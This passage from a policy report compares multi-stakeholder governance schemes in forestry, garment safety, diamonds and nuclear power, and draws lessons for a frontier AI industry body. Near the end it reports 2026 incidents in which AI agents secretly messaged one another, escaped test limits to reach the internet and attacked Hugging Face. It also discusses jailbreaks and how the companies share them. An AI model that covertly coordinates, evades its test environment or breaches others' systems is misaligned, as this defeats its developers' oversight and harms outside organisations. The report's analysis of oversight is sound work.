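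Certification may have had this result because it required few changes that affected the trees. An earlier study by Blackman and other co-authors examined more than 1,000 corrections that auditors had requested from 35 certified Mexican forests. Most were for minor procedural issues, and they dealt more with social, economic and legal matters than with the environment. Strict rules have little effect if the forests that apply already meet the expensive ones.

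Results from other countries conflict. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) found that FSC certification in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008 but increased the area of small gaps inside the forest. *Inviting oversight* (Rana and Sills, 2024) found lower forest loss under the FSC in the Brazilian Amazon, though the result held less well in some regions. *When do extraction rights help forests?* (Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no reduction in deforestation or degradation in the Peruvian Amazon.

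Dröge and her co-authors used satellite data on forest loss in more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019. They expected the FSC to reduce forest loss more than the PEFC because its rules are stricter, but they found no significant association between certification and lower forest loss. National totals could hide local successes, but the researchers also give figures that suggest why even good rules might fail. About 85 per cent of certified forest is in Europe and North America, far from the worst tropical deforestation. Worldwide, farming for commodities such as beef and soy causes about as much forest loss as forestry does, and cattle ranchers have no reason to join a timber scheme.

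Chile offers a more direct comparison between industry-run schemes and those involving environmental groups. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find effective recipe for slowing deforestation* describes how Robert Heilmayr and Eric Lambin compared the industry's CERTFOR with the FSC and with a moratorium started by environmental groups. They concluded that schemes with more cooperation between companies and environmental groups did better. Under the FSC, companies turned 13 per cent less natural forest into plantations. A few large companies own much of Chile's plantation land, which probably made it easier for the schemes to cover the businesses responsible for the damage.

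### The Accord and the Alliance

Two safety schemes for garment factories followed the Rana Plaza disaster. Global and Bangladeshi unions negotiated the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with clothing companies in May 2013. Some American companies refused to sign the Accord because it was legally binding. Led by Gap and Walmart, they launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety two months later. The table draws on Donaghey and Reinecke's comparison, for which they interviewed 69 people.

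| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, from 20 countries | 29, all but one North American |
| Governing board | Three company and three union seats; chair from the International Labour Organization | Four company seats, three outside experts and an independent chair; a local manufacturers' representative until July 2015 |
| Role of unions | Signatories with votes | Advisory committee |
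| Binding duties | Pay fees, maintain orders from Bangladesh for two years, accept arbitration | Pay fees |
| Factories covered, October 2016 | 1,646 | 770, half of them shared with the Accord |
| Factories cut off by September 2016 | 41 | 97 |
| Inspection reports | Published online | Published online |

The Accord covered more than twice as many factories as the Alliance, so its demands did not stop companies from joining. But the Alliance had cut off about 13 per cent of its factories, and the Accord only 2.5 per cent. The Alliance may have started with somewhat worse buildings, since its early inspections sent 3.9 per cent of factories to a government panel as potential threats to life, compared with 2.3 per cent for the Accord. That difference is too small to explain the whole gap. The Accord may also have persuaded more owners to make repairs, or its unions may have been reluctant to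 cut off factories where their own members would lose their jobs.

Repair figures don't show which scheme had the stronger standards. The Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of required repairs when it closed at the end of 2018, and the Accord reported about 90 per cent at around the same time. But a scheme can improve this figure by suspending the factories that are furthest behind, and the Alliance suspended a larger share of its factories than the Accord did. Donaghey and Reinecke noted that Bangladesh's garment factories had had no other major accident by the time they wrote, which reflects well on both schemes but doesn't show which was better.

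The Accord and the Alliance differed most clearly in how they protected workers who reported danger. To be protected under the Accord, a worker only had to believe that a building was unsafe, while the Alliance required "an imminent and serious danger" to the worker's life. A factory that punished a worker for raising safety concerns lost the business of every Accord company, but each Alliance company decided for itself whether to keep buying from it.

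The Accord acted on its rule. At a Dhaka factory called Dress and Dismatic, managers forced nine workers to resign after union members had reported an overloaded floor. The Accord investigated for six months and ordered the factory to reinstate them with back pay if it wanted to keep supplying Accord companies. The factory complied in December 2015. The owner of another factory, BEO Apparel, refused a similar order and closed the factory.

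The Alliance acted faster. When a dangerous factory closed, the Alliance paid workers up to two months' wages from its own fund, often within days, and left the employer to pay the other two months. The Accord promised as much or more, but wanted employers to pay and workers to negotiate. Of eight factories that shut, one had seen its workers paid in full and three had seen them paid in part, while negotiations at the other four were unfinished. Some union officials, including signatories of the Accord, preferred the Alliance's speed.

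The Alliance, which gave workers no vote, also gathered far more information than the Accord. Its telephone helpline took 98,580 calls between July 2014 and October 2016, and about a fifth of the issues raised concerned safety, such as locked exits and cracked columns. The Accord received 67 formal complaints. The helpline may have missed problems that callers could not easily describe, and two thirds of its users were men, although most workers in the industry are women.

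Competition made the Alliance stricter. American students protested that it had no worker representatives, and labour groups kept comparing it with the Accord. In response, the Alliance created its advisory labour committee. Nine months after its launch, the Alliance banned reprisals against workers at the committee's request. So an advisory body can change a rule, at least when a stricter rival makes the omission embarrassing. The two schemes also agreed on common inspection standards and accepted each other's audits. Donaghey and Reinecke expect such "levelling up" only if one scheme includes labour as a party and outsiders watch both closely.

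### Union seats or a binding contract?

The Accord had both union seats and a binding contract, and the Alliance had neither, so comparing their overall results cannot show how much each feature contributed. We can still trace some results to one feature or the other. The duties to maintain orders and accept arbitration came from the contract. On the steering committee, union members pressed companies to help pay for repairs and compensation, but the minutes record complaints that companies were doing too little. A labour activist recalled that the companies were "really slow" to put pressure on their suppliers.

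Arbitration gave the unions more leverage. In 2016 the two global unions that had signed the Accord took two companies to arbitration in The Hague, and both companies settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers. The unions could bring these cases because they were parties to the contract, and they could have done so without seats on the steering committee.

However, a contract needs somebody willing to enforce it. If only companies had signed the Accord, they would have had the same reason to be lenient with one another as inspectors borrowed from rival companies have. Union involvement and the contract therefore strengthened each other. The legal right to make a claim probably disciplined companies more than the committee seats did.

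The unions obtained this right only after the Rana Plaza collapse. In 2012 labour groups had proposed an earlier version of the agreement that needed just four companies to take effect, but too few signed. After the collapse, more than 200 companies signed the Accord.

### What carries over to AI

The Accord's companies bought clothes from the factories that its inspectors visited. If a factory failed, the companies had to find another supplier, but their own shops stayed open. In a body of AI developers, a failed inspection could stop a member from selling its own product, so members have much more reason to resist strict rules. A closer equivalent would be a group of companies that use AI, such as the industrial customers in the Appia Foundation. They could sign a contract with civil society groups promising to stop buying from developers that failed an inspection.

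Pressure from ordinary buyers is harder to reproduce in AI. Shoppers can look for a label on wood or a brand name on a shirt, but someone who uses a chatbot on a bank's website may not know which company built the model, and sees no safety label that would help them choose another bank. Civil society's approval is therefore worth less to an AI developer than to a timber or clothing company, unless governments or large customers ask for it.

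Outsiders can also check less in AI than in forestry or construction. Satellites detect forest clearing, and an engineer can measure a column. Independent testers can grade a released model's answers, as MLCommons does, but they can't see the results of the developer's pre-release tests. A civil-society representative could vote for a strict rule and never find out whether anyone followed it. An AI body would need to give independent inspectors access to members' models and records, and let the outside voters read the inspectors' reports.

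The ban on reprisals would be easier to copy. An AI company's employees may learn of a failed test long before anyone else, just as the garment workers saw the cracks. A safety body could protect any employee who reasonably believes a model is dangerous, without requiring proof that lives are at immediate risk. The Alliance's experience suggests that companies can adopt a version of this rule even where outsiders only advise them, but the penalty for breaking it should not be left to each member.

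An AI body could easily write the FSC's voting system into its statutes, but civil-society groups would need their vote when the body adopts its first standard. If six developers wrote that standard and added a civil-society chamber later, the chamber could stop them from weakening it but could not make them strengthen it. To limit delay, civil-society groups could vote on the level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model, while specialists update the tests.

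It is also less obvious who should cast these votes. Unions represented some of the garment workers directly, although only 65 of about 1,500 Accord factories had a registered union at the time of the disaster. The people an AI-assisted attack might harm could live anywhere and belong to no common organisation, so civil society groups would have to speak for people who had not chosen them.

A frontier body would be more vulnerable than either industry to members leaving. The Accord could lose one of its 200 companies with little effect on its coverage, but if one developer left a body of six, the body would lose a large part of what it was set up to control. Each developer's threat to leave would therefore carry more weight in a vote. A fixed-term contract, like the Accord's five-year one, would weaken that threat, especially if an outside signatory could take a developer to arbitration for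 breaking a promise to delay a dangerous model.

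## When does a civil-society seat carry real influence?

A civil-society representative has real influence when companies need her agreement to act, and when she has enough time, money and information to decide whether to give it. Companies needed that agreement under the Forest Stewardship Council's voting rules and the Bangladesh Accord's contract. Most forms of participation do not require it. Two prominent groups, Access Now and Global Witness, resigned from bodies where they thought their presence was changing too little.

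### Six forms of participation

The table ranks six forms of participation from weakest to strongest, by how much the companies in a body can do without outsiders' consent.

| Form | What outsiders gain | What united companies can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | A chance to object to a draft | Ignore the objections |
| Advisory committee | A regular hearing, often before a draft exists | Reject the advice, or appoint friendlier advisers |
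| Working-group membership | A hand in writing the text | Outnumber outsiders in the group; change or shelve the text at the board |
| Minority board seat | A vote, and sight of the budget and board papers | Outvote outsiders on every motion |
| Equal vote | Companies cannot pass a rule alone | Block any stricter rule; pass a weaker one by winning over one outsider |
| Veto | Power to stop any decision that the veto covers | Do nothing; act on matters outside the veto; block stricter rules if they have a veto too |

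Even a low-ranking seat can carry influence. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's ban on reprisals came from an advisory committee, though a stricter rival was also putting pressure on the Alliance.

Comments also carry less weight the later they come. JTC 21, the joint committee of two European standards organisations that writes technical standards for AI, submits its drafts to a public enquiry. As ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains, any interested party in a member country can respond, even without belonging to the national standards organisation. But by then the drafters have decided what the standard covers, and a critic has to persuade them to reopen finished work.

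### How much a vote is worth

A board seat's influence depends on how many votes a motion needs. Suppose a board has nine members, six from AI developers and three from civil society.

| Votes needed | Outsiders whom six united companies must persuade | Companies that three united outsiders must persuade |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 |

If a decision needs five votes, the six companies need an outsider's support only when at least two of them dissent. A threshold of seven lets the three outsiders block a decision by voting together, but the companies can get past this by persuading the outsider most willing to compromise. The higher threshold also makes rules harder to tighten, because the outsiders then need the support of four companies instead of two.

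If companies and civil society each had six votes and a majority was seven, each side would need one vote from the other to win. The companies would probably find it easier to vote together, because they share a commercial interest, while a union, a consumer group and a privacy charity may want quite different things.

### MSI Integrity's review of 40 initiatives

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 international multi-stakeholder initiatives that set standards affecting human rights and have some way to check or report on compliance. Most deal with farming, forestry, fishing, mining or energy, and only one, the Global Network Initiative, is specific to technology. The research began at Harvard Law School in 2010. Over a decade, the researchers interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules and policies, and observed meetings. For some questions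 they examined a smaller group, such as the ten oldest and ten newest initiatives.

Among the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98 per cent included both industry and civil society. Only 13 per cent included people from affected populations, such as farm workers or villagers near a mine, and none gave them a majority. MSI Integrity found that civil-society groups generally had to win companies' support for major reforms. Opponents could delay the reforms, which used up the groups' small budgets.

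Monitoring was weak too. Most initiatives did not require unannounced audits or spot checks, and of the 18 that could discipline members, only 11 published a list of those they had suspended or expelled. Almost a third had no complaints procedure for victims. Of the 27 that had one, seven disclosed the outcomes of specific complaints, six formally offered complainants help, and three required input from the people harmed when deciding on a remedy.

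MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives had failed as a way to hold companies accountable, although they could be good places for learning, dialogue and building trust. It wants governments to treat the existence of an initiative as a sign that regulation is missing.

The evidence that the initiatives have weak procedures is stronger than the evidence that they failed. Only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on affected people in the previous five years, so nobody knows how much good most of them did. The review also counts the Sustainable Forestry Initiative and PEFC, two schemes with close ties to the timber industry, alongside the Forest Stewardship Council, so its totals cannot show whether initiatives in which civil society holds more power do better than the rest.

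Bennett Freeman replied to the review on the website of Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. He had co-founded the Global Network Initiative and served on the boards of two other initiatives in the review, so he was partly defending his own work. He argued that the founders had meant to supplement governments that would not act, and that it was too early to dismiss the model. But he conceded that it is hard to show even a correlation between companies' commitments and results. He also named specific flaws, such as the lack of trade unions on the board of the Fair Labor Association, which monitors working conditions in clothing supply chains.

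Freeman and MSI Integrity both want more law. They disagree mainly about whether better rules could repair the initiatives or whether companies will always control any body that depends on their goodwill. The Accord suggests that an enforceable contract can reduce that dependence, and MSI Integrity itself considers legally enforceable, worker-led schemes a better model.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

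Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019 and left in 2020. When it joined, it wrote that ethical principles could only be a first step and had to be accompanied by binding safeguards. The Partnership had no power to create such safeguards.

In its resignation letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It said it had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now also wrote that it wanted an outright ban on technologies such as facial recognition that enable mass surveillance, but that members' views differed too widely for the Partnership to support one.

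VentureBeat (2020) reports that the Partnership had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human-rights groups, and the founders had promised such groups equal representation on the board. But even a board majority could not have made Amazon or Microsoft stop selling facial recognition. Both companies announced temporary moratoriums on sales to police in June 2020, during mass protests in the United States. The Partnership had published an educational resource on the technology that year without taking a position on its use. On this issue, public pressure probably influenced the companies more than their fellow members did.

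Terah Lyons, the executive director, answered that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership's programmes had been running for only two years. She expected its work with companies to produce results over the following year. She cited two examples of progress: Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a challenge on detecting deepfakes, and work on fairness and transparency, though she declined to name organisations that had taken part in the fairness and transparency work. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

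Any later change is hard to attribute to the resignation. The Partnership's 2023 practices for synthetic media came more than two years after the letter, covered a different subject and were voluntary. Access Now was also only one of more than a hundred members, and the Partnership could still cite Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union as members. Both stayed while campaigning for bans elsewhere.

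### Global Witness and the Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process is a certification scheme for rough diamonds, launched in 2003 to stop rebel groups from financing wars through the diamond trade. Although governments run it rather than industry, it illustrates the position of a group that can speak but not vote. The campaign group Global Witness exposed the trade in 1998, helped to create the scheme and then served as an official observer.

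Global Witness left the scheme on 5 December 2011. In its statement, it blamed the scheme for failing to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and for taking no serious action over years of rule-breaking by Venezuela. It also complained about the Marange fields in Zimbabwe, which the army had seized in 2008, killing around 200 miners. In June 2011 the scheme's chairman allowed exports from Marange on his own authority, according to Human Rights Watch (2011), and several campaign groups walked out of the meeting. That November, the scheme approved exports from two companies at a plenary that the campaign groups boycotted.

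The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry in the scheme, called Global Witness's departure counterproductive in a statement reproduced in *WDC's Thoughts On Global Witness' Decision To Leave KP* (Hawk, 2011). The Council also defended the scheme's record, arguing that only Marange operations that demonstrated compliance could export and that Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela were both under suspension (Mines and Communities, *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme*, 2011). An Antwerp industry body was more conciliatory and asked the scheme's current and incoming chairs to re-engage with Global Witness, according to JCK, a jewellery trade magazine.

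The scheme's central rule has barely changed since. It still defines conflict diamonds as those that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments, which leaves out violence by a country's own army. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reports that attempts to widen the definition failed in 2019 and 2025, and that the Council's president was still asking for a decision when the 2026 plenary opened on 30 November. Changing the definition requires consensus. Ian Smillie, another of the scheme's founders, wrote in 2011 that the consensus rule gave each of about 55 members a veto and had blocked almost every reform for seven years.

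The campaign groups that stayed in the Kimberley Process achieved only a little more. They work through a Civil Society Coalition, which asked in 2011 for independent monitoring, graduated penalties and a small professional secretariat, among other reforms. By 2026 the industry's representative supported one of these demands and was pressing for a secretariat budget. The coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) reports that, after more than eight years of pushing, the coalition's wording on "systematic or widespread violence" had come close to consensus. States then disagreed about whether the wording should cover their own forces. The coalition had also tried a boycott in 2016, when it objected to the United Arab Emirates as chair, but JCK reports that mediation broke down.

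Governments that profited from the existing definition lost little when a critic left, and could block her proposals if she stayed. A threat to leave is more useful where buyers or regulators treat a group's presence as a mark of quality, because the remaining members then lose something too. A group can use this threat only once. If it announces which reforms it wants and by what date, the body has a reason to act before the group resigns.

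### What it costs to take part

If a working group takes four days of a representative's time each month, including reading drafts, that is 48 days a year, or more than a fifth of one person's working time. This is about 4 per cent of total staff time at a charity with five employees, compared with about 0.01 per cent of engineers' time at a developer with 2,000 engineers.

Travel costs can also limit a group's influence. Kimberley Process plenaries have taken place in Kinshasa, Dubai and New Delhi, and if a group can afford to attend only every other meeting, the other members will settle matters without it.

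Civil-society members also need specialists for technical work. A member can object to a proposed test for dangerous biological knowledge only if she or a colleague understands both biology and AI, and developers compete to hire people with that expertise. Without access to the models, she may also not know whether a safeguard is impossible or just expensive.

Grants from member companies could help civil-society groups pay for specialists but would create a conflict of interest. If the Frontier Model Forum gave a vote to a group with a grant from its AI Safety Fund, the group would be voting on rules for its own funder. Even if no company threatened it, the group would have reason to avoid a dispute if it planned to apply for another grant.

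### Who writes Europe's AI standards

These limits are visible in JTC 21, a committee nominally open to many interests. Its work has legal weight because a company that follows the resulting standards can be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the EU's AI Act.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) counted 143 participating members, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). Companies and consultancies accounted for 55 per cent of them. Another 23 members (16 per cent) came from academia and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society, which leaves about a fifth in other categories.

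The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it had an interest in finding a high corporate share, and its count may be incomplete. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a committee of more than 300 experts from over 20 countries but does not break them down by the interests they represent. Civil-society members would make up only about 4 per cent of 300 experts if the Observatory found them all, and 9 per cent if it missed the same proportion of them as of other groups.

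A better count would need a public list of participants. The Observatory complained to the European Commission that no such list existed. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes transparency as a key principle of standard-setting and part of the committee members' code of conduct. The Observatory later complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry.

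National standards bodies cast the formal votes, so headcounts measure only who drafts and argues. Even so, 79 people employed by businesses can attend more meetings and propose more text than 13 people from charities and unions. Most of the experts the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted identified prohibitive barriers to civil society's participation, including the time required, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry.

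### Four remedies

Paying civil-society representatives is the most direct way to address their shortage of time. The EU already funds some organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests in standard-setting, though they cannot vote on the standards. An industry-led AI body could do the same. Four half-time representatives and one full-time technical adviser would cost about $600,000 a year, at $200,000 for each full-time post. That is a fifth of the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue, but very little for six of the world's largest technology developers. The companies should commit the money for several years and let an independent trustee distribute it, so that representatives' pay does not depend on how they vote.

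If the board picks the outsiders, it can pick agreeable ones, and paying them would do little to prevent that. Outside groups can instead choose their own representatives, as the Kimberley coalition does. Its coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, handed over to Abu Brima in November 2025. Somebody still has to decide which groups may choose. A rule could exclude any group that gets more than, say, 5 per cent of its income from member companies, which would also stop companies from setting up friendly charities to fill the seats.

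Published dissents are the easiest remedy and need no change in voting power. VentureBeat reports that the Partnership on AI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. If members had been free to attach dissents, Access Now could have published its case for a ban alongside the Partnership's material on facial recognition, and journalists could have asked Amazon and Microsoft to respond. However, a dissent matters only if somebody outside reads it and can put pressure on the companies. Members may also speak less openly in meetings if they expect the argument to become public.

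Only reserved votes prevent companies from acting alone. The nine-member board described above could give outsiders a veto without making strict rules harder to pass by requiring seven votes to weaken a rule but only five to strengthen it. Companies would then need at least one outsider's vote to relax a safeguard, while outsiders would need the votes of only two companies to tighten it. The board would have to agree in advance who decides whether a change weakens a rule, since many amendments relax one requirement and tighten another. Companies might also start with modest rules if they knew they could not easily reverse them, which is another reason to give outsiders a vote on the first standard.

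Developers have little reason to accept such an arrangement unless a government or large customers demand it. A government could also take the most political choices away from the body. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a "twin track" proposal under which the European Commission would preside over the drafting of standards that support digital laws. On this view, existing standards organisations work well for making products compatible and for setting minimum levels of health and safety protection. If the same approach were applied to frontier AI, a public authority would decide how much danger is acceptable and the industry body would work out how to test for it. Civil-society groups would still have to compete with company lobbyists for officials' attention, but the companies would no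 longer have the deciding vote.

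## What does confidentiality do to a body's output?

Civil-society members who have a vote still need to know what the companies know. Companies will usually tell rivals about their own failures only in confidence, but that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much a body is doing. American nuclear operators kept their joint inspections secret and their plants became much safer, though a federal regulator also inspected them. The Frontier Model Forum's private exchanges have no comparable check.

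### Why silence is ambiguous

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It makes her company's model explain how to attack a power station and may work on rivals' models too. A warning would help the rivals, but if it leaked, attackers could use the jailbreak before anyone fixed it. Her managers will let her send the warning only if they trust everyone who receives it.

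Outsiders have to judge the exchange by what the body announces. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a body is equally likely to be working or idle. A working body has, say, a 95 per cent chance of announcing that its members are sharing information successfully. An idle one may have an 80 per cent chance of announcing the same, because its staff and members want the credit. After reading the announcement, the observer should put the chance that the body works at

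0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54

The announcement has hardly changed the observer's view. Suppose an independent reviewer then inspects the body's records, and a working body passes nine times in ten while an idle one passes once in ten. A pass raises the chance that the body is working to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent.

The reviewer can announce a pass without publishing technical details, such as descriptions of jailbreaks, that could help an attacker. Publishing the number of warnings mostly risks embarrassing the members.

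### The Forum's information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or tampered training data. Information about threats covers attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including clues to who is responsible. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could do widespread damage, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or acting autonomously.

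Only member companies receive the information. The Forum first tested sharing with less sensitive material, alerting researchers at other members to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's threat reports. The agreement lets recipients use the information for nine purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting...* (2026). All nine concern safety or security, such as improving safeguards and designing tests, so a company may not use a rival's weakness in a sales pitch. The Forum also designed the agreement to comply with competition law, which limits what rivals may tell each other.

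The agreement is voluntary. The Forum does not explain in its public descriptions whether a member has to share a serious weakness, how quickly it should share it, or whether every member receives every warning. A company could read the others' warnings and send none of its own. Outsiders could not detect this free riding, though other members might.

The Forum's web page *FMF Information Sharing* describes a mandate to create a trusted channel between industry, civil society and government, but the channel so far connects only the six companies.

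In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear" in *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, part of an outside assessment of AI companies. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks. It had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on dual-use prompts (requests that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose). The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

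In May 2026 the Forum called the first year's results promising and said the exchange had made members' models safer. It did not name an improvement, date a warning or give the number of warnings members had sent in either text. Most of this is therefore weak evidence, like the announcement in the example above. The test datasets are stronger evidence because an idle body would find them harder to produce, but the Forum considers some such material too sensitive to publish.

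The May brief also distinguishes sharing among companies from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a public authority of a particular event, often because the law requires it. The Forum wants lawmakers to define reportable incidents narrowly and to leave most near misses to voluntary channels. It also warns that if sharing a problem with other companies creates a duty to report it, companies will share less.

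That warning is plausible, and a regulator that receives a thousand trivial reports could miss a serious one. But the Forum's members would have to obey any reporting law, so they benefit from a narrow one. Near misses also provide early warnings. Under the Forum's approach, the public might never learn that an AI agent had escaped its test environment if its developer stopped it before it did any damage.

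### The agent incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all members of the Forum, each reported that their models had breached other organisations' systems or their own test limits. The best documented case is OpenAI's. Eastland reports in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in May. They were trying to reach the internet to solve their assigned tasks, some of which were impossible without it. They later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

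The agreement seems to be meant for incidents like these, since the Forum lists autonomy among the capabilities of concern. But no public source appears to show that members used it to warn one another. Eastland's report does not mention the Forum, and no title on the Forum's publications list up to the end of July refers to the incidents. The list does include a brief on security practices for AI agents, but it came out in early June, before OpenAI had discovered what its agents were doing.

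A private warning would leave no public trace, so this silence does not show that the channel failed. OpenAI also could not have warned anyone in May or June, because it had not yet noticed the messages. A fairer test would begin in early July, when an outage led OpenAI to discover that the agents had reached the internet. If OpenAI told the other members within days and they checked their own test environments, the agreement worked. The Forum could settle the question by publishing the dates when OpenAI sent a warning and when the other members finished their checks.

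OpenAI's staff described the incident at a security conference in Las Vegas, giving more detail about that one failure than the Forum has given the public about its whole exchange. Fear of embarrassment therefore can't explain all of the Forum's secrecy, at least once an incident is already public.

### The nuclear operators' secret grades

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is the strongest case for secrecy. American reactor operators founded it after the Three Mile Island accident, and all of them joined. Joseph Rees studied it for his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to the operators' shared reputation.

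Roughly every two years, the Institute sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes permanent inspectors and specialists from other operators. They watch the control-room crew, follow maintenance work and interview staff, then tell the plant's managers and the company's chief executive what they found. The Institute grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

The Institute does not publish its reports or grades, but it shares the grades with other operators. Rees describes annual meetings at which the Institute's president told the assembled chief executives how each plant had done. An executive with a bad grade had to sit among people whose businesses his plant was endangering. He could not dismiss them as ignorant or hostile, as he might have done with journalists or protesters.

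Bad grades also cost money. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires the operators it insures to belong to the Institute and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Because the operators share the insurer's losses, each has a financial reason to want the others inspected properly.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends a similar arrangement for AI: a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few major developers against catastrophes. Its author, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, doubts that developers would set one up unless governments required the insurance.

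If an operator ignores its findings, the Institute can write to the company's board, suspend its membership or turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators were sleeping on duty. The plant's owner later lost two top executives, after the Institute's criticism reached the regulator. According to Rees, the Institute had been pressing the plant's managers to improve for years before the shutdown, with little success. Peer pressure alone had failed, and during those years the plant's neighbours did not know about the problems the Institute had found.

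### Did the secrecy make plants safer?

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and roughly one a year by the mid-1990s. These shutdowns are a useful measure because each one means that something went wrong and strained the safety systems. Rees's evidence that the Institute contributed comes from interviews, documents and the history of particular plants. He shows that managers changed their procedures after inspections, which is better evidence of cause than the falling totals alone.

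But other things changed in the same period. After Three Mile Island, the regulator stationed its own inspectors at every plant, demanded better training and began publishing grades. Operators also gained experience, and there were fewer new reactors, which tend to have more faults. Later, competition in electricity markets made an idle reactor more expensive. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that market reform and consolidation of ownership raised nuclear plants' operating performance by about 10 per cent. Those reforms began in the late 1990s, so they cannot explain the earlier fall in shutdowns.

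Because every operator joined, researchers cannot compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemical companies. Rees considered the regulator essential, because operators cooperated with the Institute partly to avoid something harsher. The Institute probably made plants safer, but nobody can say by how much, or how well it would have worked without the regulator.

The effect of secrecy is harder still to isolate, since plants received both private grades from the Institute and public ones from the regulator. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen analysed leaked Institute reports and complained that the regulator's public assessments left out many of the problems those reports described. Public Citizen opposed nuclear power, but its complaint supports the operators' argument that inspectors write more frankly in private, and also shows that the public was not told about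 many of the problems they found.

Even with secrecy, inspectors could miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel that both the Institute and the regulator had missed. Acid had eaten through the lid until only a thin steel lining was left to hold in the pressure.

The nuclear operators had two advantages that AI developers lack. In the 1980s most were local monopolies, so a company that helped another fix its plant lost no customers. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, a presidential commission considered the Institute as a model for offshore drilling and noted that oil companies compete more and guard more secrets. AI developers are more like oil companies in this respect. The public could also check the nuclear industry's results, though not the Institute's work, because operators had to report every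 unplanned shutdown to the regulator. AI developers have no comparable measure that everyone accepts.

### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative combined confidentiality with a formal role for civil society. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Yahoo had earlier given the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist. All four groups have seats on its board. Member companies promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand personal data or the removal of content.

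An independent assessor examines how each company handles such demands, using internal documents, interviews and past cases. The company can withhold legal advice, trade secrets and anything the law forbids it to disclose. The assessor reports confidentially to the board, which decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to keep its promises and is improving. The Initiative then publishes a summary.

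This arrangement gives the public more than the Forum does. When rights groups on the board agree that a company has passed, they have seen evidence that the public has not, and they have their own reputations to protect. But the board passed every company in its first three rounds of assessment, published in 2014, 2016 and 2020. Readers of the summaries can't tell whether all the companies deserved to pass or whether the "good faith" standard is too easy to meet.

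The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that helped found the Initiative, left in October 2013. That June, former US National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden had revealed how the agency obtained data from large American internet companies. Secrecy orders prevented the companies from discussing much of this even with other members. The Foundation wrote that it could no longer put its name to joint statements that relied on what companies told it about their security and internal processes. It left because it could not check what it was endorsing, unlike Access Now, which left the Partnership on AI because it thought companies were not changing.

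In July 2016 the Initiative announced that Yahoo and four other companies had passed its assessment. That October Reuters reported that in 2015 Yahoo had secretly built software to search all its users' incoming email for US intelligence. Yahoo called the report misleading. If it was accurate, the law probably stopped Yahoo from telling the assessor, and the rights groups on the board had approved the company without knowing about the searches.

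A rights group's name reassures people even about matters the group cannot see. The board could limit this problem by listing in each summary the subjects its assessor could not examine.

### Publishing totals

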